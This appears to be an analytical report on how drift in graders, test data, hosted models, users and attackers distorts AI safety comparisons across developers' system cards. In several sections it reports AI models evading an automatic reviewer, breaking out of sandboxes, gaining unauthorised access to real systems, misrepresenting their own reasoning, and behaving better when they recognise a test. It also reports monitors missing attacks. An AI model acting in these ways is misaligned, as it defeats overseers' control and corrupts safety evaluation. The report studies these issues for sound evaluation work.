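The reported gap for bias has changed. In *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post about the study, Gringras put it at 16.2 points, with 83.0% safe answers in multiple-choice form and 99.2% in open-ended form. The October version of the study gives 94.3% for multiple choice and the same open-ended score. Anyone who had copied the earlier gap as a baseline would now need to replace it.

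Gringras compared the set-ups within one study, so the results show how large the bias could be if a developer changed set-ups between measurements, but not how often developers do so. Gringras also has a possible conflict of interest, having built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Without that model, the map-reduce effect shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear.

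A comparison can still be unfair when every set-up uses the same grader. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by searching for keywords, which often mistook the long explanations that scaffolds produce for partial compliance. The rate of information leaks in intermediate steps was 39.3% under keyword grading and 4.4% under a language-model grader. Keyword grading would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

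A grader can also become less accurate when a mitigation changes how a model writes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit based on 6,442 human-checked examples, warns that graders can lose accuracy on models or defences other than those used to validate them. Developers can remove grader drift by grading the old and new outputs on the same day with the same grader, but they still need human labels from both systems to find out whether the grader makes more mistakes on one of them.

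## Re-measured baselines in AI developers' safety reports

For many of its system cards, OpenAI runs earlier models again alongside the new one. The same models reappear from card to card, so readers can see how much a baseline changes.

Most of the scores below come from tests that OpenAI calls Production Benchmarks. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI noted that its recent models already scored close to the maximum on its standard tests for disallowed content. It has since added harder tests based on difficult conversations from real ChatGPT use. A language model grades the responses, and the score is the share that do not break OpenAI's policies. A score of 0.90 means the grader found violations in 10% of the responses.

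### The same models in successive system cards

The next table shows how OpenAI's Instant models, which give quick replies in ChatGPT, scored on requests for help with nonviolent illicit behaviour. The 2025 scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where the category has slightly different names. The 2026 scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

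| Model | November 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.656 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | | 0.827 | 0.832 | 0.947 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | | | 0.921 | 0.927 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | | | | 0.957 |

GPT-5.3 Instant's lead over GPT-5.1 Instant fell from 26.5 percentage points in March to 2.0 in May. Over the same period, GPT-5.3 Instant went from 8.9 points ahead of GPT-5.2 Instant to 2.0 points behind.

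GPT-5.5 Instant's safety improvement over GPT-5.1 Instant is 30.1 points with the baseline from the March card and 5.0 points with the baseline from the May card. The 25.1-point difference is the change in GPT-5.1 Instant's own score between the two cards. Subtracting 25.1 points from every comparison would not solve the problem, because GPT-5.2 Instant's score rose by 11.5 points over the same two months and GPT-5.3 Instant's by 0.6.

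An old baseline can also hide a deterioration or make an improvement look like one. The table below compares GPT-5.5 Instant with earlier models on three tests. HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations, and its figures omit the correction for answer length that OpenAI introduced in May.

| Comparison for GPT-5.5 Instant | With the March baseline | With the May baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour, against GPT-5.1 Instant | +30.1 points | +5.0 points |
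| Graphic violence, against GPT-5.3 Instant | −7.8 points | −16.4 points |
| HealthBench, against GPT-5.3 Instant | −3.2 points | +3.0 points |

These are some of the largest shifts. The March and May cards share seven categories of disallowed content and three older models, which makes 21 pairs of scores. Eleven differ by 1.4 points or less, and only four by more than 5 points. A baseline copied at random would probably be close enough, but a reader could not tell which scores had changed.

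Baselines can shift within weeks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published on 27 October 2025, includes a test of whether the model encourages unhealthy emotional dependence, on which the August version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.507. In the GPT-5.1 card, published sixteen days later, the same version scored 0.688. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945, an improvement of 0.257 over the August version's score in the same card, but of 0.438 over its score in the October addendum.

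Scores on a test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, changed even more. In October the August version scored at least 0.926 in each of four categories. In November OpenAI reported a single overall score of 0.683 for it on a test of the same name. No average of the October scores could be that low, so averaging alone can't explain the drop.

OpenAI deserves credit for running old models again, which makes these shifts visible, and for warning readers about them. The March card says that for earlier models, "Values may vary slightly from values published at launch". "Slightly" is accurate for most of the scores, but not for a change of 25 points.

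The December card seems to be a partial exception to the practice. GPT-5.1 Instant's scores match those from November to three decimal places in all ten categories that the two cards share. A model's answers usually vary from one run to the next, so OpenAI probably copied these scores. Even this one-month gap may have affected the jailbreak comparison. In December OpenAI said it had removed the examples that all its models handled safely, yet GPT-5.1 Instant's score was still 0.976. If OpenAI removed them after November, GPT-5.2 Instant took a harder test than its baseline did, and the drop from 0.976 to 0.878 is partly an artefact. If it had removed half of the examples, GPT-5.1 Instant's failure rate would have doubled from 2.4% to 4.8%.

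### What could have moved the scores

OpenAI has not explained the 25-point change, and the published scores fit several causes, which may have acted together.

New test conversations are one possible explanation. OpenAI also sometimes reorganises its categories. In May it merged the tests for hate and harassment, and it renamed a violence category "gore" but said the underlying test was the same. Yet GPT-5.3 Instant had the lowest graphic violence score of the three older models in March and the highest in May. The reason is unclear, though the test may have changed in some other way.

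OpenAI may also have changed the grader. In December it investigated GPT-5.2 Instant's poor jailbreak results and attributed some of the failures to grading errors. It also found grading errors in a test with images and planned to fix that grader. A corrected grader could easily raise some models' scores more than others', as happened when researchers rescored old texts with Perspective API.

The models themselves may have changed. OpenAI tests the latest version of each earlier model, which may differ from the version it launched. On HealthBench, GPT-5.3 Instant's answers averaged 2,140 characters in March and 1,724 in May. A new grader can't shorten an answer, so OpenAI must have changed the model, its settings or the way it ran the test. OpenAI confirmed that it had updated its HealthBench software and recomputed the old scores. But GPT-5.2 Instant's answers stayed about the same length,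 which makes a change specific to GPT-5.3 Instant more likely.

Chance explains some of the smaller changes in scores. On a test about personal data, GPT-5.1 Thinking, a model that reasons before answering, scored 1.000 in November and 0.931 in December. A test of 29 conversations would give those scores if the model failed none the first time and two the second. OpenAI does not publish how many conversations each test contains, so readers can't calculate error bars.

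Chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise from 0.656 to 0.907 for nonviolent illicit behaviour. A rise that large would be within the normal range of random variation only if the test had about 20 conversations or fewer, and no share of so few conversations rounds to 0.656. OpenAI could narrow down the cause by grading its saved March responses with the May grader.

### Tests built from an earlier model's failures

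Running two models side by side does not guarantee a fair comparison. OpenAI states in each card that it built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Such a test favours the next model, even if that model is no safer overall.

Suppose an old model and a new model each respond badly in 10% of all conversations. A developer builds a test from 1,000 conversations in which the old model failed. On this test, the old model fails 800 conversations, because some of its original failures were due to chance. The new model has different weaknesses and fails only 500. The old model therefore scores 20% and the new one 50%, although they are equally safe. If the developer had built the test from the new model's failures instead, the scores would have been reversed.

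Part of the gap between the old and new models is regression to the mean. Rerunning the old model removes that part by raising its score from 0% to 20%. The remaining 30-point gap arises because the test concentrates on the old model's particular weaknesses, and neither a rerun nor a larger test would remove this gap.

According to the October 2025 addendum, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October to respond better to people in distress, and created two tests to go with the update. One covers conversations in which users show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the other is the emotional-reliance test. OpenAI then ran both tests on the August version as well.

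| Test | August version | October version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 | +65.3 points |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 | +46.9 points |
| Eleven other categories | 0.653 to 0.933 | 0.706 to 0.959 | −0.8 to +12.5 points |

The August version was one of the existing models when OpenAI built the new tests, so its low scores partly reflect how OpenAI chose the conversations. But OpenAI meant the update to improve these two areas specifically, so we would also expect a larger gain there if it worked. We can't separate the two explanations using the scores alone.

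The format may add to the old model's disadvantage. According to the GPT-5.1 card, these tests typically use very long conversations in which a past model has responded badly several times. The model being tested then continues the conversation. A model shown its own mistakes may be more likely to repeat them than a model with a different style, although OpenAI has not published an experiment on this.

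Tests of this kind are still useful, because a developer needs to know whether a new model repeats known mistakes, and conversations that every model handles well can't reveal differences between models. The scores measure how many known failures the developer has fixed, but they are much weaker evidence of how many new ones it has introduced.

The problem is most obvious with jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a fixed set of attacks written by other models, which were instructed to break through the defences of past GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, resisted 5.8% of the attacks seeking high-risk biological information, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 97.3%. OpenAI explained that the earlier models' low scores were expected because the attacks were written to defeat them. Half of the attacks came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training Astra.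 This tests whether Astra learned more than a list of known attacks, but the attacks still targeted its predecessors.

OpenAI's other jailbreak test is fairer in this respect, because the attackers adapt their approach to each model's replies. Astra also did better than earlier models on that test, so its advantage does not come only from being tested with attacks designed for other models.

Another way to avoid the problem is to use ordinary tasks that nobody selected for failure. OpenAI replayed tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool, with different models, and another model flagged bad behaviour such as exceeding permissions. Astra received about 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol received 42 serious flags on 50,319 tasks, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 36%. Serious flags were so rare that this estimate is very uncertain even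 with 50,000 tasks, with a rough 95% interval of 6% to 57% if the flags are treated as independent.

Testing on prompts selected for their resemblance to past failures does not always exaggerate an improvement. In December 2025 OpenAI measured how often its Thinking models misrepresented their own reasoning or actions. On prompts resembling those that had previously led to deception, the rate fell from 11.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 5.4% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a 54% drop. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic it fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, a 79% drop. But on coding tasks that OpenAI had designed to be impossible, the rate rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. OpenAI considered some of the additional cases arguably harmless, because the model had made an honest attempt at a task that did not match the code it was given.

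### The claim of 65% to 80% fewer undesired responses

With the October 2025 addendum, OpenAI published a more accessible account, *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Its main claim is that the update reduced responses falling short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. The range combines OpenAI's estimates for three areas, based on real ChatGPT traffic. The baseline is the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August.

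OpenAI also supported the claim with automated tests of the August and October versions and with psychiatrists' and psychologists' ratings of more than 1,800 responses. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, rather than with the August version. The table shows the reduction in undesired responses. The percentages for the automated tests are calculated from the published scores.

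| Area | Real traffic, against August GPT-5 | Automated tests, against August GPT-5 | Clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% | 42% |

All nine figures show an improvement, and most are large, so the new model very likely responded better, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. The automated tests show the biggest reductions in the two areas for which OpenAI had just built tests around its models' failures. The clinicians' figures are lower, but their baseline is a different model, and the clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of ratings.

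The traffic estimates are the hardest to assess. OpenAI did not disclose:

- the dates on which it measured the old and new models
- whether the two models served users at the same time or one after the other
- the number of conversations in each measurement
- the rates of undesired responses before and after the update
- error bars
- whether it used the same definitions and grader for both measurements

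A percentage reduction is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, because a 65% fall could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%.

If OpenAI measured the models one after the other, drift could account for part of the reduction. The company first has to find the relevant conversations, and it says its definitions and methods are still developing. Suppose its detection system finds 1,000 serious conversations in August, and the model responds badly in 20% of them. By October the system also finds 1,000 milder conversations, and the model responds badly in only 2% of those. The overall rate falls to 11%, a 45% reduction, even though the model hasn't changed.

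OpenAI was also expanding access to crisis hotlines in ChatGPT, adding reminders to take breaks and starting to route sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The routing could alter the mix of conversations that the default model received. For self-harm, OpenAI attributed the 65% reduction to the new model and additional safeguards together, so that figure does not measure the effect of the model update alone.

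None of this shows that the claim is wrong. OpenAI may have run the two models at the same time with the same grader, which would remove most of these concerns. It acknowledged that rare conversations are hard to measure, and warned that later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones as its tools change. That warning also applies to comparing an August baseline with an October result, unless OpenAI measured both with the same tools.

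### Simultaneous tests on real users

Two weeks later, OpenAI reported a comparison with better protection against drift. Before launching GPT-5.1, it ran A/B tests, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one. Those who keep the old model are equivalent to concurrent controls.

The next table shows the A/B results alongside the ordinary test results. It compares GPT-5.1 Instant with the October version of GPT-5 Instant, and GPT-5.1 Thinking with GPT-5 Thinking.

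| | Ordinary tests | A/B tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health, Instant | Worse (0.944 to 0.883) | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Mental health, Thinking | Better (0.466 to 0.684) | Slightly better, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, Instant | Worse (0.986 to 0.945) | Worse, low confidence |
| Emotional reliance, Thinking | Worse (0.812 to 0.785) | Better, high confidence |
| Self-harm, Instant | Slightly better on both tests | No clear change, low confidence |
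| Self-harm, Thinking | Slightly worse on both tests | Better, low confidence |

In three of the six rows, the two methods give results in opposite directions. Some of these disagreements may be due to chance. But the methods also measure different things, since the ordinary tests use unusually difficult conversations and the A/B tests include whatever users write.

OpenAI described the A/B results as having "wide error bars" and did not publish the numbers behind them. The error bars are wide because the relevant conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If each model answers a million messages, about 100 of each model's messages will be relevant. If the old model responds badly to 10 of these and the new one to 5, the apparent reduction is 50%, but a rough 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 83% to an increase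 of about 46%.

OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version on emotional reliance in real use. The October version had replaced the August version as ChatGPT's default more than a month earlier, and OpenAI did not say whether the August version was included in the same A/B test. If it was not, OpenAI was comparing GPT-5.1 Instant with data from an earlier period, as it may also have done for the 65% to 80% claim.

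Simultaneous measurement is more informative when the behaviour is common. The fall in deception in ordinary traffic, from 7.7% to 1.6%, was measured in large samples from A/B tests before GPT-5.2's release. With 10,000 responses per model, the 95% interval for that difference would be only about 1.2 points wide. Self-harm and psychosis come up much less often, so a developer needs either a far larger A/B test or artificial conversations to measure them.

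### Comparability notes in other system cards

OpenAI's warnings have become more explicit. In the GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026, OpenAI wrote that scores found only in older cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones. Its reasons included changes in policies, graders and test data.

The same card contains an example. OpenAI published it on 3 September and added results for two smaller models on 22 September, using slightly updated versions of several tests. One test checks whether a model tries to get around an automatic reviewer that has blocked its action. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of attempts in the original results and 7.3% in the update. On another test, the rate at which it attacked off-limits parts of the testing system rose from 55.4% to 59.6%. OpenAI also reran GPT-6 Astra on the updated tests, and it still made no such attempts on either.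 The updates did not change the conclusion about Astra, but they could have changed a comparison between two models with similar rates.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports safety results as differences from Gemini 3.0 Pro. The differences for multilingual safety, questions about images, tone and unjustified refusals are all smaller than half a percentage point. Google DeepMind notes that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards because it has refined its graders and updated its test questions. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* has a similar note about capability benchmarks, such as those for mathematics and coding.

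Publishing only differences makes it harder to copy an outdated baseline, but it also hides the level of safety each model started from. Adding up the differences from successive reports to measure progress over several generations would give an unreliable total if each difference came from a different version of the test. A developer could avoid this by running a much older model on the same test as the latest two.

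For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its tests of longer conversations to reflect new threats and found that the model performed comparably to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison is sound if Anthropic also ran the updated tests on Sonnet 4.6.

The product around a model also affects its safety results. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model handled harmful requests better with the additional safety instructions it receives on claude.ai than without them. OpenAI ran its May 2026 tests of disallowed content without ChatGPT's additional safeguards. Developers can reasonably test with or without such protections, as long as the old and new models get the same ones.

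## When the AI system, its users or its attackers change between measurements

Using the same grader and questions for both measurements removes drift in the scoring, but the system under test can still change between measurements, and so can the people who use or attack it.

### Hosted models that change under the same name

Most outside researchers don't have a copy of the model they test. They send text to a provider's computers through an API, a connection between programs, and name the model they want. The provider can change the model behind that name, the hidden instructions sent with each request, the safety filters or the hardware, and the researcher sees only the replies.

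Suppose a hosted model complies with 20% of harmful requests in March but only 13% in September, because the provider retrained it in July. If a researcher adds a filter in September and compliance falls to 12%, the filter has reduced it by 1 percentage point. Comparing that result with the March baseline would suggest a reduction of 8 points. The researcher can discover the error by repeating the test in September with the filter off. However, researchers can't run new tests on the March model to compare it with a later one, because the provider now serves the retrained model under the same name.

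Some model names are meant to refer to different versions over time. According to Google documentation quoted in *Silent Updates* (2026), an auto-updated Gemini name always points to the latest stable model. Other names include a version number or date, which suggests that the model will stay fixed. *Silent Updates* examined nine providers and found that seven published numerical safety results and six compared successive versions. The main problem is therefore the lack of what the paper calls binding, a link between the published scores and the version that users reach, rather than a lack of testing.

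*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a larger audit that appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covered seven model developers and six companies that host models. To connect a safety score to a live system, a reader would need to know which version the developer evaluated, an identifier for the version now in use, and which changes would trigger a new evaluation. None of the 13 providers publicly documented all three. Some may keep such records internally, but outside researchers can't use them.

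The audit also probed live services. Behaviour differed between hosts of the same open model, DeepSeek V3, and between languages within one service. One probe sent the same requests for 30 days, and the audit reports that behaviour can also vary over time. Without a public link between the live service and an evaluated version, nobody outside the provider could tell whether a new model, a filter or something else had caused the variation.

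One name can cover two models at the same time. Anthropic explains in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests to Fable 5 on some sensitive topics. These safeguards took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average, but a safety test of dangerous requests could trigger them far more often. Anthropic later retuned them, and Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. A tester who compares the two versions through the public service is therefore also comparing how often each one hands requests to another model.

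### Detecting a change from one token

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to detect unannounced changes to a model behind an API. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities that the API returns.

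These numbers wobble even when the model stays the same, partly because the provider processes requests in batches and the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic. A single difference therefore proves nothing. Chauvin and colleagues collect several replies from each date, average the log probability of each token, and calculate

S = the average, over all tokens, of |mean on date 1 − mean on date 2|.

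If three tokens average −0.5, −1.8 and −3.0 on Monday and −0.6, −1.5 and −3.2 on Tuesday, the differences are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, so S is 0.2. To judge whether that is unusually large, the method shuffles the replies between the two days many times and recalculates S each time. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give an S of 0.2 or more, the p-value is 0.003 and the service has probably changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. It could reliably detect the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. About 6% had to be removed before a mathematics quiz could detect the change, and 50% before a comparison of longer written answers could. Across all the alterations, the method's advantage over the quiz was small enough to be due to chance, but the method was much cheaper. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks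 for a year would cost about $0.14 with the method and $332 with the quiz.

They then checked 189 live endpoints, each a single model as served by one provider, every hour for more than four months in 2025. They flagged 37 suspected changes, counting only large, abrupt shifts. This table groups their results by provider.

| Providers | Endpoints | Total years of tracking | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
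|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven providers of open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI, xAI and Azure | 37 | 11.3 | 3 | 0.3 |

If every endpoint in a group changed at the same average rate, about 40% of the endpoints in the first row and 12% of those in the second would change at least once in six months. The higher figure is for open-weight models, which might surprise a researcher because anyone can download such a model and keep it fixed. The company that hosts the model can still change the software, the numerical precision or the default instructions.

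None of the 37 changes has a confirmed cause. Chauvin and colleagues had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, although one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a software update from a new model, and a change it detects may have no effect on safety. It can also miss changes that matter, such as a filter that acts only on dangerous requests and leaves the reply to "x" unchanged. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

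Other methods work without log probabilities from the provider. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses only the text of the replies and costs less than $0.16 for 200 requests, but the auditor must run a copy of the claimed model for comparison. *AgentProv* (2026) examines which tools a model selects and also needs a trusted reference. Neither can show whether a closed model has changed since last year unless someone has access to a reliable copy of the old version.

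These audits are designed to catch providers who substitute a different model, and to ignore harmless differences in settings. *CertClaim* (2026) criticises earlier tests for flagging an honest provider's configuration change as a substitution. Sensitivity to configuration changes is useful when comparing safety scores over time, because new default instructions can raise or lower the rate of harmful answers even if the model's weights are identical.

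A researcher who detects a change still has to find out whether it affects safety. *RADE* (2026) proposes running the same requests through two versions and measuring

D = the share of requests for which the type of outcome differs,

where the type might be an answer, a refusal or a referral to a human. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, an update makes a model answer 40 that it used to refuse and refuse 40 that it used to answer. The refusal rate is unchanged, but D is 8%, and the 40 newly answered requests deserve a look. D can't reveal a change in the content of an answer. It will also be above zero for a model whose replies vary by chance, so the researcher needs to run the old version twice to see how much variation is normal.

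### Users who ask different things

Developers also measure harm in real conversations, where an unchanged model's score can change because people ask it different things. In a hypothetical example, a developer reviews 100,000 conversations before an update and 100,000 after it.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive conversations | 1,000 harmful of 10,000 (10%) | 480 harmful of 4,000 (12%) |
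| Ordinary conversations | 450 harmful of 90,000 (0.5%) | 576 harmful of 96,000 (0.6%) |
| All conversations | 1,450 harmful (1.45%) | 1,056 harmful (1.06%) |

The overall harm rate fell by 27%, even though the updated model does worse in both kinds of conversation. The fall comes entirely from the smaller share of sensitive conversations. That share may have shrunk because the developer launched the product in offices, where people mostly ask for help with documents, or because interest faded in a news story that had prompted many distressed messages.

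The bias from a changing mix equals the change in the share of sensitive conversations multiplied by the difference in harm rates between sensitive and other conversations. Here the share fell by 6 points and the rates before the update differed by 9.5 points, so the changing mix lowered the overall harm rate by 0.57 points. The worse model raised it by about 0.18 points, so the observed fall was 0.39 points.

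The developer can correct for this by applying the new harm rates to the old mix of conversations. With 10% of conversations at a 12% harm rate and 90% at 0.6%, the overall rate is 1.74%, a fifth higher than the original 1.45%. But this corrects only for differences the developer has recorded. If the sensitive conversations became milder, the 12% would be too low, and splitting the data into two kinds would not reveal the change.

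An A/B test gives both models the same expected mix of users at the start, but each model's responses can then change its mix. A user who gets a refusal may rephrase the request three times, which adds three sensitive conversations, or may switch to another company's model. If the user switches, the harm rate on the service would fall, although the user might still get the harmful answer elsewhere.

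### Human trials in which the AI tool changes

Both the model and its users can change during a human uplift study, which gives some participants access to an AI system and measures how much better they do at a task than a control group. Governments and developers use these studies to judge, for example, whether a model would help an amateur with dangerous biology. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. Fifteen of the 16 studies they discussed were randomised trials, and the median study had 110 participants.

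Random assignment still protects the comparison with the control group, but an update to the model, its safety filters or its settings can change the treatment during the study. Paskov and colleagues call this a threat to intervention fidelity, the match between the treatment participants receive and the one in the study plan.

Suppose the original model raises the success rate by 10 percentage points and an updated version raises it by 25. If the provider installs the update after 60% of participants have finished, the trial will find an average effect of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 25, or 16 points. That average is valid, but neither version had an effect of 16 points, and the effect of the version now in use is 9 points larger.

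Estimating the two versions' effects separately afterwards is rarely practical. With 110 participants split equally between the groups, only 22 in each group would have taken part after the update. For success rates near 50%, the estimated difference between the two versions' effects would have a standard error of about 19 percentage points, larger than the true difference of 15.

The control group can drift too, because AI is now part of many everyday tools and participants without official access can easily open a chatbot of their own. Suppose a study last year found success rates of 45% with AI and 30% without, and a new study finds 52% with and 42% without. The uplift has fallen from 15 points to 10, although people using the new model did better than either group in the earlier study. The smaller figure may be the right one for deciding how much risk this release adds, but it would be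 misleading as evidence that AI has become less useful to attackers.

One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well participants can use AI now with how well they could use the same model after a few more years of practice. A short trial can measure only the first. Interviewees also proposed versioned snapshots, which would keep the model the same throughout a trial. But a snapshot may be out of date by the time the results come out, and its users will have become more skilled.

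The interviews explain how these problems arise, but not how often an update has changed a study's result. Only one of the 16 researchers interviewed worked at an AI company, and companies are the ones that know when their models change.

### Attackers who improve

Attackers learn from failed attempts and share what works, so a defence usually becomes easier to break as it ages. These invented figures show how often attacks succeed against two models.

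| | Last year's attacks | This year's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 50% |
| New model | 5% | 30% |

The new model is safer in both columns. But a developer who tests it with this year's attacks and copies the old model's published score will compare the new model's 30% with the old model's 20% and conclude that the new model is less safe. If the developer instead uses only last year's attacks, they will report a success rate of 5%, even though current attackers succeed 30% of the time.

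If people used the old model last year and use the new one now, the comparison of 30% with 20% shows that the risk they face has risen, even though the new model is better. A security team planning for next month needs to know that, but it can't use the comparison to decide whether the new defences were worth building.

The strength of the attacks can affect a score more than any plausible difference between models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a retired monitoring system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of successful harmful actions in standard tests and up to 23% when the researchers prepared the attacks more carefully. The institute did not measure how quickly real attackers improve, so we can't estimate from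 these figures how much a score would change in a year.

Rerunning the old model with today's attacks is fairer than copying its earlier score, but it can still favour the new model. Attackers have had a year to study the old model and perhaps a week to study its replacement. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks was an extreme case, since the attacks targeted GPT-6 Astra's predecessors. A fairer test would also give attackers the same time and resources against each model.

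Defenders also update their systems after release. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform that runs several versions of its filters side by side and never alters a deployed version. It can also run a new filter on real requests without affecting the replies. A developer with such a system can test the old and new filters on the same attacks, while one that overwrites the old filter cannot repeat the earlier measurement.

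### Models that recognise tests

Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, include a test of whether models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5 and close to the 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model. Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

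A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will get a better score as its recognition improves. If it recognises a share a of the scenarios, its measured rate of bad behaviour is

a × (rate when it recognises the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it does not).

Suppose an old and a new model both misbehave 5% of the time when they recognise a test and 40% of the time when they don't. The old model recognises 20% of the test scenarios, so its measured misbehaviour rate is 33%, while the new one recognises 80%, so its rate is 12%. Both misbehave 40% of the time in ordinary use, where neither mistakes the situation for a test.

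Rerunning the old model would give 33% again. A rerun removes differences caused by the date of the test, such as a new grader. Recognition is a property of the model, so the difference remains even if both models take the same test in the same hour.

Test recognition alone could explain the fall from 39% to 3.1% only if Mythos 5.2 recognised about 92% of the scenarios as tests. This assumes that Mythos 5 recognised none of them, and that Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly in the scenarios it recognised and just like Mythos 5 in the rest. If Mythos 5 recognised some too, the figure would be higher.

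Anthropic measured test recognition in a different set of tests, its automated behavioural audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator examines the model's internal activity as well as its words, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made.

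| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

If Mythos 5.2 also recognised 43% of the sandbox scenarios and never misbehaved in those, its rate in the remaining scenarios would be about 5.4%, still a large improvement on 39%. But recognition can vary widely between tests, and a sandbox with an obvious weakness may look especially artificial. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists as a limitation that recognition may be more common than the company believes. The improvement is probably at least partly real, but these figures don't show how much of it would carry over to ordinary use.

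Separate evidence indicates that the older model's behaviour was a real problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which Mythos 5 had internet access and ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the permitted scope that affected real people and organisations. This supports taking the 39% seriously, but it doesn't show how Mythos 5.2 would behave in the same situation.

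Recognising a test may also make behaviour worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. A model that treats its targets as imaginary may attack more freely. A new model that recognises more tests could then look more dangerous than its predecessor, even if it is equally safe in ordinary use.

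Finding the direction of the bias therefore requires an experiment. According to cheema, the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Anthropic could estimate it by running each model on two versions of the same scenarios, one with obvious signs of a test and one without, and comparing how much each model's behaviour changes.

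## Designing AI safety comparisons that allow for drift

Testing both versions at the same time is the surest way to keep drift out of a comparison. When the old version is no longer available, researchers have to rely on saved outputs or on other models measured at both times, but these methods correct for fewer kinds of drift.

### Running both versions together

To measure the effect of a new safety filter, a developer can send every test prompt twice, once with the filter on and once with it off, in random order. One grader then scores all the replies without knowing which version produced them. Both versions share the same grader, questions, testing software and underlying model, so a change in any of these since the last test can't explain a difference in their scores. The method doesn't help if the developer built the test from the old version's failures, or if one version recognises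 tests more often than the other.

Random order protects against changes during the test. If the developer runs all the prompts without the filter in the morning and with it in the afternoon, and the provider updates the model at noon, the comparison becomes a small before-and-after study, which mixes the filter's effect with the update's.

Both versions also need to be graded by the same version of the grader. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had 20 language models review papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 put 82% of the main sample on the "accept" side and the newer Opus 5.5 put only 12% there, although each switched sides for only one paper when Guo ran it again. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the gap between the two was 52 percentage points. When Guo told both models that about 30% of submissions are accepted, they still differed by 79 points.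 Giving instructions to different grader versions is therefore a poor substitute for using the same one.

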